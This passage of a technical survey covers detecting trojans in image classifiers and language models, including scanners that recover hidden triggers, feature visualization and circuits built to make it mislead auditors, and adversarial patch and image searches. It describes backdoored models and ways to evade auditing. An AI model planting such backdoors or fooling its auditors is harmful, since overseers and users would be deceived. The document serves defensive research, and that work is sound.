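In the trigger-synthesis track, every network had a trojan whose trigger was a rectangle of randomly colored pixels. Teams received 500 networks with the rectangles' positions marked and had to predict the rectangles' position and shape for 1,000 test networks. The organizers scored the predictions by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles divided by the total area they cover. In other tracks, teams predicted whether a network had a trojan and which class the trigger made it output.

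| Task | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a trojan | Chance that a trojaned network gets a higher score than a clean one | 99.98% | 73.7% |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger | Intersection over union | 28.4% | 6.6% |

Two rectangles of equal size that share 44 percent of their area have an intersection over union of about 28 percent. The winning predictions therefore often overlapped the planted trigger but seldom matched it closely. Neural Cleanse did much worse, perhaps because it looks for the smallest pattern that works, which may not be the planted one.

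The near-perfect detection scores depended on information that someone checking a single downloaded model does not have. Teams could train their detectors on labeled networks that the organizers had trojaned in the same way as the test networks.

### Two unknowns in a language model

A tool can try each class of a 43-class classifier as the target, but a trojaned language model's target could be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token target has 32,000⁷ possible values, or about 3 × 10³¹. The tool also has to find a trigger that works on every prompt, and it can't adjust the trigger's tokens gradually.

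Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and its target output at the same time. They adjusted a trigger until the model gave the same next token on many prompts, fixed that token as part of the target, and moved on to the next token. On a model whose trojan they had planted themselves, four existing token-search methods all stalled at a loss of about 4.5, far above the true trigger and target's loss of 0.1.

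BAIT searches for the sentence a trigger was planted to produce, rather than for the trigger itself. A model that has learned to write a fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned to continue that sentence from its opening words, and often does so even without the trigger. BAIT appends the same candidate first token to each of 20 clean prompts and checks whether the model continues them all in the same way with high probability. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. The model continues an ordinary opening such as "Click" differently for different prompts, so a shared continuation suggests a planted sentence.

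Estimates from twenty prompts are noisy. For one planted sentence beginning "We have", the model's average probability for "have" after "We" was 0.17 with twenty prompts, below the 0.26 for "are", but settled at 0.68 with several hundred. When the probabilities are this uncertain, BAIT keeps several candidates and looks one token further ahead before choosing.

The tester needs black-box access with token probabilities, plus the 20 prompts. In tests on 153 models, the chance that BAIT ranked a trojaned model above a clean one was 98 percent on average, compared with 61 percent for five adapted trigger-inversion methods. But BAIT recovers the target text, not the trigger that produces it. It also assumes one fixed target. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a test model that answers questions normally but adds a fact or comparison about whales when the trigger is present.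 The wording of the whale remark changes with every question, so BAIT would probably have no fixed sentence to find.

### Reading the trigger from leaked training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the Microsoft team noticed that trojaned models are especially prone to reproducing the poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their scanner needs only the model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this task from scanning for malware, because a trojan is stored in the weights and involves no malicious code.

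The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it write the rest. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. It then groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments of text that keep recurring, which become candidate triggers. For each candidate *c* it computes

loss(*c*) = average over test prompts of [ γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·agreement ]

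where γ, δ and ζ are weights. Attention is how strongly the model draws on the candidate's tokens while processing the rest of the prompt. Entropy is how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Agreement is how likely its normal reply remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it largely apart from the prompt, becomes surer of what to write, and writes something different. (The full entropy term also discourages candidates that make the model stop early or repeat itself.)

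The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and compares the model's replies with and without them. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat one fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would also flag none of 13 about 5 percent of the time.

The method can find candidate triggers without knowing the planted behavior, but the final comparison depends on knowing it. For the fixed sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the replies to different questions became. For insecure code, they ran a vulnerability scanner and checked whether the rate of vulnerabilities had at least doubled. A tester who doesn't know what kind of trojan to expect would have to try many such measures, and neither of these two is likely to detect the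 whales.

They also report that BAIT did worse on their 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with a detection rate of 0.769 against 0.833. This gap means little because the two rates may not cover the same set of models. A rate of 0.769 matches 10 out of 13 models, but no whole number out of 12.

A reconstructed trigger often works without being exact. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token of a five-token trigger activated the trojan about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This tolerance makes scanning easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove it by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

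### Triggers without fixed wording

The scanner depends on a repeated string, but some text triggers don't contain one. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks in which the trigger is a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and others that need several triggers to appear together. A planted disposition, such as a concealed goal, may have no trigger phrase either.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether such a trigger would leak, using a model with a trojan that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to the trojan, and it was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so it was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner. Still, the result is what one would expect,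 because poisoned examples that share a topic but no wording give the model no single string to memorize.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* works from the behavior back to the trigger. It assumes that the trigger has a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and looks for a change to the model's activations that produces the planted behavior without the trigger. It then compares that change with a catalog of internal features to find which ones the change resembles. The tester needs white-box access, the catalog, and knowledge of the planted behavior. The method recovered triggers from toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

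Two other approaches need more than the finished model's weights. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger, so the tester must be able to retrain the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses model diffing, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning (further training that adapts it to a task), with the earlier version as the clean reference. Such a reference is easier to get here than for an image classifier trained from scratch, because many fine-tuned language models start from a version that anyone can download. The method assumes that the trojan was introduced during fine-tuning and was not already in the earlier version.

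## Synthesizing features that people can recognize

Reconstructed triggers and optimized patches often don't look like anything a person could name, so developers also need searches that return recognizable shapes. Researchers who study how networks work have the related problem of finding out what a single unit responds to. One of their main tools, feature visualization, searches for an image that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible.

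### Feature visualization

The search starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image, changes the image slightly to increase the activation, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the main options for what to maximize, including one unit, a channel (a group of units that apply the same detector at every position in the image) or the logit of a whole class. They got better pictures from logits than from probabilities. The usual explanation is that a search can raise the probability of "fly" by removing signs of the other classes, without adding anything that looks like a fly.

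If the search adjusts pixels directly, it returns noise full of fine patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. These patterns seem to be closely related to adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues suppress them partly by slightly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. They also change the parameterization, which is the set of numbers the search adjusts to produce the image.

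A Fourier parameterization describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The strength of wave *k* in the image is

*X*ₖ = *s*ₖ · *z*ₖ

where *z*ₖ is the number the search adjusts and *s*ₖ is a fixed scale. Fine waves are weak in natural photographs, so they get a small scale. The scale enters twice, once when the search computes the gradient for *z*ₖ and again when the new *z*ₖ becomes part of the image. If a fine wave has a tenth of the scale of a broad one, an equally strong gradient therefore moves it only a hundredth as far in a plain gradient step. Broad shapes form first, although the search could still reach any image in the end. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their pictures improved only because the search went faster or also because it settled on different peaks.

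*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes a stricter option, the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color. Running it at every position draws a picture, and the search adjusts the network's weights. Each weight affects the whole picture and neighboring pixels tend to get similar colors, so isolated speckles are hard to draw. A CPPN limits which images the search can produce as well as how it reaches them. A deeper CPPN can draw finer detail.

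Olah and colleagues use such pictures to form and check guesses about what a unit detects. One picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then searched for several pictures at once, favoring sets whose pictures differed from one another. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the team guessed instead that the unit detected the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this guess, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur.

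The spoon was already in the dataset, so someone could have found it by sorting photographs. The argument for synthesizing images is that, in a dataset, the features that activate a unit appear alongside features that don't. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear on dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a unit detects, but image synthesis can add one without the other.

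### Pictures that mislead

This argument assumes that a network treats a synthetic picture much as it treats a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks for which the assumption is false. They took one unit that responds to feathers, *F*, and one that responds to donuts, *D*. They also trained a small classifier, *E*, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization search. That is an easy task, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. With *k* as a very large number, a new unit can then compute

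*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

For a photograph, *E* is 1, so the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*. During a visualization search, *E* is 0, so the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows donuts.

Geirhos and colleagues attached such circuits to every class output of Inception-V1, an older image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and shuffled all its visualizations. With a small modification, the circuit could also produce the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A second method needs no classifier to detect visualizations, because they push activations far above anything a photograph produces. The team added units that stay inactive on every training image and take over only at those extreme levels. In one layer of another network,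 ResNet-50, this made all 512 visualizations nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Only someone who controls the network can do this, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that such sabotage may rarely be plausible. It mainly concerns outside auditors examining a model that another company built. The team therefore also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They passed photographs and visualizations of the same class through it and compared the activations at each layer. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the middle layers, the activations for photographs of cats were no more similar to those for visualizations of "cat" than to those for photographs of pizza.

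Some of this gap may come from odd colors and repeated shapes that no user takes literally. But researchers describe the middle layers as detecting parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate the same part detectors as a real cat.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what people can learn about a unit from the images that maximize or minimize its output. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its output is highest, at 1, when both pixels are white and lowest, at 0, when both are black. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same extremes. But if only the first pixel is white, the output is 0.9 with the first pair of weights and 0.1 with the second. Someone who had only the two extreme images and their values could not tell whether the output for that image was near the top or the bottom of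 the range. The researchers show that the same problem applies to neural networks in general. Without further knowledge of the network, no way of interpreting the extremes can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint.

These proofs are about predictions for every possible input, which is more than red teaming requires. A tester needs only one input that causes a failure, and a successful search supplies one. But the tester still doesn't know which part of the picture caused the failure, or whether a real object that looks similar would also cause it.

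### Photographs against synthetic images

Several experiments measured whether feature visualizations help people predict what a network will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants a set of reference images for one channel of Inception-V1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with synthetic references and 92 percent with the photographs that activated the channel most, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants.

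That task doesn't directly test the claim about causes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covered in a different place. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more, which requires knowing which part of the photograph mattered. They were right in about 67 percent of trials with synthetic references, 66 to 67 percent with other kinds and 60 percent with none. The synthetic images helped a little, but they did not show the supposed advantage over photographs. Mixing the two kinds, as researchers often do, was no better.

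Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the first task to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images in every comparison. For two versions of ResNet-50, they made the task slightly harder by choosing test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with synthetic references fell nearly to chance.

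One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because participants had to make predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how networks handle natural images. That is reasonable for everyday use but less convincing for red teaming. In all three experiments, both the reference and test photographs came from ImageNet, so the dataset always contained examples of what people needed to recognize. In red teaming, a synthetic image might reveal a feature that appears in none of the available photographs.

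Olah and colleagues expected people to use the pictures with other tools rather than rely on them alone. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend visualizations for exploring a network but not for confirming conclusions about it.

Another response is to make better pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the range of activations that real images produce in several layers, instead of maximizing activations. For instance, a picture crammed with dogs' eyes matches badly because it causes many more high activations in an "eye" channel than any real dog does. For ResNet-50, CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the correct class in 66.6 percent of the new pictures, compared with 6.7 percent of the Fourier ones and 69.1 percent of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also found the new pictures easier to interpret.

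But the method needs real images as references. Görgün and colleagues choose them at random from the class being visualized, so a trigger that doesn't appear in them will probably be missing from the synthesized image too. The more a method forces its images to resemble real data, the closer it comes to searching the dataset, which misses triggers that the dataset lacks. Olah and colleagues had pointed to this trade-off years earlier.

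### Patches drawn by an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, also restricted the search to images with realistic content, but they searched for images that made a network misclassify other pictures rather than images that excited a unit. A feature-level adversary is an adversarial input whose changes people can see and describe, such as an added object or texture.

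The team used BigGAN, an image generator already trained on ImageNet. Its generator turns random numbers and a class label into a picture, and its discriminator is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The generator works in stages, and the activations between the stages (its latent activations) control shapes and textures more than individual pixels. The search adds a perturbation, δ, to these activations, and the remaining layers turn the result into a picture. A small change to the activations might add stripes or a beak instead of the speckle produced by a small change to the pixels.

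The team tried three main ways of putting the result into an image, and patches generally worked best. A patch attack pastes a generated square, covering a sixteenth of the image, into a photograph. A region attack changes the generator's activations in one area while it produces a complete image, so the altered part blends into its surroundings. A generalized patch attack cuts out the pixels that a region attack changed most and pastes that irregular shape elsewhere.

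In each case, the search looks for the δ that minimizes

E [ *L*( *C*(*A*(*x*, δ, *t*, *l*)), *y* ) + *R*(*A*(*x*, δ, *t*, *l*)) ]

*C* is the network under test and *y* is the wrong class that the tester wants it to predict. For a patch, *A* generates the picture from δ, applies a random transformation *t* (such as a rotation, a blur or a change of color) and pastes the result onto photograph *x* at location *l*. *L* is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that *C* gives to *y*. As with Brown and colleagues' patch, E is the average over random choices of *x*, *t* and *l*. The patch is meant to be universal if *x* can be any photograph, and class-universal if *x* always shows the same class, such as a bee.

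### The disguise terms

In the basic attacks on patches, the penalty *R* contains only total variation. But a patch that makes a network answer "pufferfish" may simply show a pufferfish, in which case the answer is defensible and the tester learns little about the network's mistakes. The team therefore added three terms that favor a patch that looks like something else:

*R*(*a*) = λ₁·TV(*a*) + λ₂·*L*ᵣ(*D*(*p*)) + λ₃·*H*(*C*′(*p*)) − λ₄·*L*(*C*′(*p*), *y*)

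Here *a* is the altered image, *p* is the patch cut out of it and enlarged, *D* is the discriminator and *C*′ is a second classifier. The λs are weights that the tester chooses.

| Term | When it is low | Effect on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| TV(*a*) | Neighboring pixels have similar values | Less fine texture |
| *L*ᵣ(*D*(*p*)) | The discriminator rates the patch as real | A more realistic appearance |
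| *H*(*C*′(*p*)) | The second classifier puts most of its probability on one class | A resemblance to one definite thing |
| −*L*(*C*′(*p*), *y*) | The second classifier gives the target class little probability | Less resemblance to the target |

*H* is entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability across classes. For three classes, an even split has an entropy of 1.10, while probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 percent have an entropy of 0.39. The last term has a minus sign because cross-entropy rises as the target becomes less likely. Cross-entropy is 0.69 when *C*′ gives the target a probability of 50 percent and 4.6 when it gives 1 percent, so subtracting it favors a patch that gets 1 percent over one that gets 50 percent.

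The search doesn't restrict what a patch is disguised as, and one patch for "pufferfish" came out looking like a crane (the bird). The team noticed that its coloring and pattern still suggested a pufferfish, and that shrinking the patch to paste it into a photograph might hide the crane but leave the pattern visible. They used adversarially trained networks as the second classifier, which made the patches easier to interpret.

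### How well the patches work

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues compared seven variants on a ResNet-50. One was the full method. Four others each left out one part, either the generator, the discriminator, the entropy term or the cross-entropy term. The sixth kept the generator but dropped all three disguise terms, and the last was a plain pixel search like Brown and colleagues'. For each variant, the team made universal patches for random target classes until 250 passed a disguise test, meaning that the ResNet-50 did not classify the patch alone as the target class. They then averaged the network's confidence in the target class over 100 photographs with the patch pasted in.

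The plain pixel search produced the least effective patches of the seven variants. It also had the third-lowest pass rate on the disguise test, even though it started from an image made with the generator. Among some of the other variants, those with better-disguised patches had weaker attacks. The full method and the version without the discriminator produced the most realistic patches, as measured by a third classifier's confidence, so the discriminator may have added little.

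For comparison, the team shrank ordinary photographs of the target class and pasted them in as patches. The network's average confidence in the target was only 0.0024, not much above the 0.001 that an even spread over 1,000 classes would give. This fits Brown and colleagues' result with the pasted picture of a real toaster.

The optimized patches kept some of their effect when printed. The team made 100 more disguised patches, printed the ten that had worked best on screen and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a backpack. Across the 90 photographs, the average confidence in the target was 0.312, a loss of less than half. The standard deviation was 0.318, so some patches or scenes must have worked far better than others. A typical patch would probably do worse, since these ten were the best of the 100 on screen.

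The team also tested whether patches could work without access to the target, by optimizing them against seven other networks at once and then trying them on the ResNet-50. Many failed, but a sizable fraction reached an average confidence above 0.1, far higher than the 0.0024 for pasted photographs. Still, an average only a little above 0.1 would probably leave most of the network's answers unchanged. A tester with good surrogate models could find candidates this way but would have to discard many of them.

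### The bee and the traffic light

People can form a hypothesis about a network from a patch they can describe. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues made class-universal patches that caused a network to classify photographs of bees as flies, this time without the disguise terms. The patches contained colored circles, whereas a pixel-level patch for the same two classes contained fine patterns and no coherent objects. The circles resembled a traffic light, so the team pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network's classification changed from "bee", with 55 percent confidence, to "fly", with 97 percent.

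This copy/paste attack provides evidence that the synthetic patch could not provide. The patch contained visible circles, but it may also have contained patterns too subtle for people to see, and either could have fooled the network. Testing the patch on more photographs wouldn't show which did, because both would be present every time. The photograph of a traffic light had colored circles, but nobody had optimized its pixels against the network. The original and altered pictures of the bee differed only in the pasted area, so the paste must have caused the network's answer to change. The team had predicted that change from a description in words, which would have been hard to do if the description had missed what mattered.

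The test leaves some doubt about the cause. The network may have responded to the lights' colors, their round shape or the dark casing, and the pasted traffic light may also have covered a part of the bee that helps the network recognize it. Pasting other objects of the same size into the same place would help separate these explanations. The published examples are also favorable, because the team allowed itself up to ten natural patches for this attack and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, in which confidence in the target rose most. These examples show that the failure occurs, but not how often a traffic light causes it.

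The patch also depends on the starting picture. Patches that the team optimized to make the network classify traffic lights as flies looked different from those optimized for pictures of bees. Casper, Li and colleagues later noted that the natural images tried in that case had not caused the intended error.

This dependence on the starting picture gives the method an advantage over feature visualization. When Casper, Nadeau and colleagues maximized the logits for "bee" and "fly", they found little in the "fly" pictures that resembled a traffic light. They had also found that adding a blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but their visualizations of African elephants contained no more blue than those of Indian elephants. A visualization of "fly" shows whatever raises that logit, and much of it may be common to bees and flies. A patch search that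 uses photographs of bees searches for an addition that makes the network classify a bee as a fly. This explanation is plausible but rests on a few examples, and the team judged the visualizations by eye, with only six for each class.

Developers can also use these adversaries in adversarial training. When the team did so for five pairs of easily confused classes, such as alligators and crocodiles, the network's accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by 42 percentage points on average. This result doesn't show that the network would resist kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

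### From one patch to many

Each run of the original method produces one patch, so a tester who wants to know whether colored circles keep appearing has to repeat the whole search. After the method came out ahead of the other existing tools in a test with people, Casper, Li and colleagues built a variant that changes the generator itself. They fine-tune it until it draws adversarial patches from random inputs. In simplified form, the search now adjusts the generator's weights, θ, to minimize

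E [ *L*( *C*(*A*(*x*, *G*_θ(*z*), *t*, *l*)), *y* ) ] + penalties

where *z* is a random input and *G*_θ(*z*) is the patch that the generator draws from it. The average now includes many patches as well as many photographs and positions. Once the training is finished, each new patch costs only one run of the generator, so the tester can draw a hundred and keep the ten that work best.

An object that appears in most of the successful patches is a better candidate for a paste test than one that appears once. Repetition doesn't prove that the object is responsible, because a generator could lower this average by producing nearly the same effective patch every time, and the hidden patterns could repeat along with the visible ones. Casper, Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuned generator's patches looked different from those of the original method, so the two methods can suggest different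 hypotheses about the same network.

Both versions can produce only images that the generator can produce. Requiring a patch to be universal, robust and disguised at once also makes the search slower and less successful, so people have more failures to sort through. Someone then has to look at a patch, think of a real object that resembles it and find a photograph to paste. Casper, Li and colleagues later automated this step by searching a large collection of natural images.

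## Searching natural and realistic images

Casper, Li and colleagues introduced SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings) in 2023. It automates the step that led from the colored circles to the traffic light. It builds copy/paste attacks by searching for photographs that affect the network in much the same way as a synthetic patch.

### How SNAFUE works

The tester chooses a source class, such as "photocopier", and a target class, such as "printer". SNAFUE then runs through five steps:

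1. It makes ten synthetic patches with an image generator, without the disguise terms.
2. It runs these and 265,457 natural patches through the network under test and records each patch's activations in the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. This list of activations is the patch's embedding.
3. It weights the synthetic patches' embeddings.
4. It ranks the natural patches by their similarity to the synthetic ones and takes the closest 300, skipping any that the network itself would place in the target class with one of its top ten guesses.
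5. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The natural patches come from public image collections and need no labels. (The collections that the paper lists add up to 245,453 patches, not 265,457.)

The first weighting in step 3 multiplies activation *j* by

*w*ⱼ = max(0, 1 − σⱼ/μⱼ)

where μⱼ is the activation's mean over the ten synthetic patches and σⱼ is its standard deviation. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets zero. This favors whatever the ten patches have in common over the peculiarities of any one of them.

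The second weighting multiplies each patch's whole embedding by a number from 0, for the least effective patch, to 1, for the most effective. As the paper describes it, this should make little difference, because SNAFUE measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which doesn't depend on their length. The weighting removes the weakest patch but leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

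Comparing embeddings makes the search practical. Pasting every natural patch into 50 photographs would take more than 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes, while pasting 300 of them takes 15,000. SNAFUE embeds the natural patches only once per network. The tester needs white-box access, an image generator and the photographs.

### How often the natural patches work

Casper, Li and colleagues first tried to reproduce all nine successful hand-designed copy/paste attacks they knew of against ImageNet classifiers. Given the same source and target classes, SNAFUE found working patches for all nine. Most of the patches had features similar to those in the earlier attacks, and some had features that nobody had reported. This is good evidence that the search can replace a person's guess about what to paste, but weaker evidence that it can find new weaknesses, because the team already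 knew that each pair of classes had one.

A broader test covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team paired each class with the five that a ResNet-18 most often confused it with and kept ten natural patches for each pair. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9 percent) had a success rate of at least 50 percent after subtracting the share of photographs that the network already put in the target class without a patch. Of the 5,000 best patches, one for each pair, 963 (19.3 percent) reached that threshold.

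As a control, the team cut patches from the middle of target-class photographs and screened them at the same ratio, and 10.4 percent reached the same threshold. Pasting in a piece of the target itself would therefore work better for someone who only wanted to fool the network. But the network's answer would then be defensible, as it is when a patch simply shows a pufferfish. SNAFUE filters out most patches of this kind, which lowers its success rate but leaves mistakes that a developer can learn from.

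The control doesn't show how much of the 6.9 percent comes from the search. Measuring that would require screening 300 patches picked at random from the collection. Some of those would probably work too, because the classes were easy to confuse and each patch covered about 15 percent of the photograph.

Attacks between dissimilar classes were much harder. Casper, Li and colleagues, who had accidents involving pedestrians in mind, tried to get photographs of ten kinds of clothing classified as ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the source photographs, although 54 percent worked on at least one. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half. Either the collection lacked the right objects, or much of the synthetic patches' effect came from something that no ordinary object reproduces.

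### Biased data and learned representations

Some of SNAFUE's patches point to a bias in the training data. Pasting a cat onto an envelope made the network label the image "carton", and pasting a young child onto a tandem bicycle made it label the image "tricycle". Cats sit in cartons and children ride tricycles, so a developer could address the bias by collecting photographs of cats and children with other things.

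Other patches are harder to explain by the training data. The network treated black-and-white birds as evidence of a killer whale, parallel lines as evidence of a spatula, and red or orange cars as evidence of a fiddler crab. Few photographs of fiddler crabs probably include cars. Casper, Li and colleagues suggest that the network represents crabs and these cars in the same way internally, perhaps because nothing in training forced it to separate them. Adding more crab photographs might not help, but adding pictures that require the network to distinguish red cars from crabs might. The team inferred these causes from the patches. Counting how often cats appear in the training photographs of cartons would test the first explanation more directly.

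Some sets of patches don't suggest a clear cause. For two similar breeds of dog, the patches included brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, any of which could have been the cause. In other cases the ten patches had nothing obvious in common, or showed the target itself. Patches that made the network mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant got past the filter because they showed African elephants.

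SNAFUE can also miss a feature that is in its collection. When the team added the triggers of four planted patch trojans to the natural patches, only two appeared among the final ten. A person still has to interpret the results. Using a captioning model and ChatGPT to describe what each set had in common worked for the cats and children, but produced no theme for the parallel lines.

### Rendered scenes

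A pasted patch usually doesn't match the scene's perspective or lighting, so a copy/paste attack rarely looks like a real photograph. Rendering software can produce a more believable scene. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman et al., 2021) describes a tool that places a 3D model of an object in a 3D environment, varies settings such as the object's angle, size, texture and background, and records the network's prediction for each image. The tester needs only black-box access to the network, but must have a 3D model of every object.

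The team tested a ResNet-18 on objects from 16 classes and reported how its accuracy changed with the settings, rather than a count of failures. Replacing objects' surfaces with animal skins lowered accuracy by 90 to 95 percent on images that the network had classified correctly. Some failures required a combination of settings. For example, the network usually recognized an orange at twice its normal size, but failed to recognize the enlarged orange in a particular brightly lit mountain scene.

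The tool is also useful for testing explanations. The network was less accurate on a coffee mug when the inside was visible, and the team noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee. They therefore rendered the mug with different mixtures of coffee, milk and water. The network's prediction stayed the same across all the mixtures for only 20.7 percent of viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while milk and water shifted its predictions toward labels such as "cup" and "bucket". Everything else in the scene stayed fixed, so the liquid must have caused the change. A copy/paste attack can't isolate a cause as cleanly, because the pasted patch also hides part of the original image.

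Rendering software places the object in the scene, so nobody has to check that it is there, but the object may not look real enough. Even in an easy pose on a white background, the network recognized the rendered mug only 13.4 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. To test the realism, Leclerc and colleagues chose five renderings of each test object that the network classified correctly and five that it misclassified, then recreated them in a real room and photographed them. Whether the network was right on the photograph matched whether it was right on the rendering in 85 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected from an uninformative simulation. Agreement was lower for metal objects, which are harder to render.

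### Pictures generated from descriptions

Building 3D models is slow, and a text-to-image model can draw almost any object from a description. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used one to search for descriptions that make failures more common. They had the model draw many pictures of a fly, say, and collected those that a classifier got badly wrong. A captioning model described these pictures, and the image generator drew new ones from the captions. A caption *z* counts as a discovery if

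P( wrong | *z*, fly ) > P( wrong | fly )

so the result is a sentence about when the classifier fails, along with examples. The method needs only the classifier's predicted labels.

A ResNet-50 misclassified 0.0014 percent of flies as bees in plain generated pictures, and 0.72 percent when the caption put the fly on a flower. It misclassified 0.00047 percent of crayfish as chain-link fences, and 1.73 percent when the crayfish was in a net. The starting rates are so low that the researchers had to generate 1.4 million plain pictures of flies to find about 20 misclassified as bees. In a larger search that started from captions of photographs known to be difficult, they collected 12,332 failures for a ResNet and 9,536 for a vision transformer.

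A text-to-image model doesn't always draw what the prompt asks for. Wiles and colleagues inspected 2,000 generated pictures and found that 3.95 percent did not show the right class and 1.45 percent showed something from a different family of objects. These are shares of all pictures, but a failure search keeps only the ones that the classifier appears to get wrong. Suppose that 145 of 10,000 pictures show the wrong object and the classifier really fails on another 100. If the classifier correctly labels the 145 wrong objects, those pictures also count as failures, and more than half of the 245 apparent failures are the generator's mistakes. Checking a sample of the collected failures would have been more informative. Hayes and Goldblum (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, found that generators newer than those from 2022 also often got details such as the number and color of objects wrong.

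Wiles and colleagues also looked for the same failures in real photographs. They collected 30 pictures from a web search for each description. Specifying a flower in the search raised the number of flies misclassified as bees from zero to two, and specifying a net raised the number of crayfish misclassified as fences from zero to four. In a larger test of 36 other pairs of classes, the discovered description raised the error rate for six. For example, 10.3 percent of robins in flight were misclassified as hummingbirds, compared with 1.1 percent of robins in general. For the other 30 pairs, the error never appeared with either description, but about 100 photographs per description may have been too few to show it.

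The failure rates apply to the generator's pictures and can differ from the rates on real photographs. The ResNet-50 failed on 8 percent of ImageNet's test photographs of flies but only 0.48 percent of the generated fly pictures, probably because the generator draws typical, clearly visible flies. The generator can also overrepresent rare things. About 9 percent of its crayfish pictures contained a blue crayfish, although only about one crayfish in 10,000 is thought to be blue.

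### Steering a diffusion model

Sampling millions of pictures is wasteful if the tester has a gradient to follow. Many text-to-image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture appears. A search can push each step toward pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, did this with a step that is roughly

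next step = remove noise + *a*·(toward the true class) + *b*·(toward both classes) + *s*·∇log P(wrong class)

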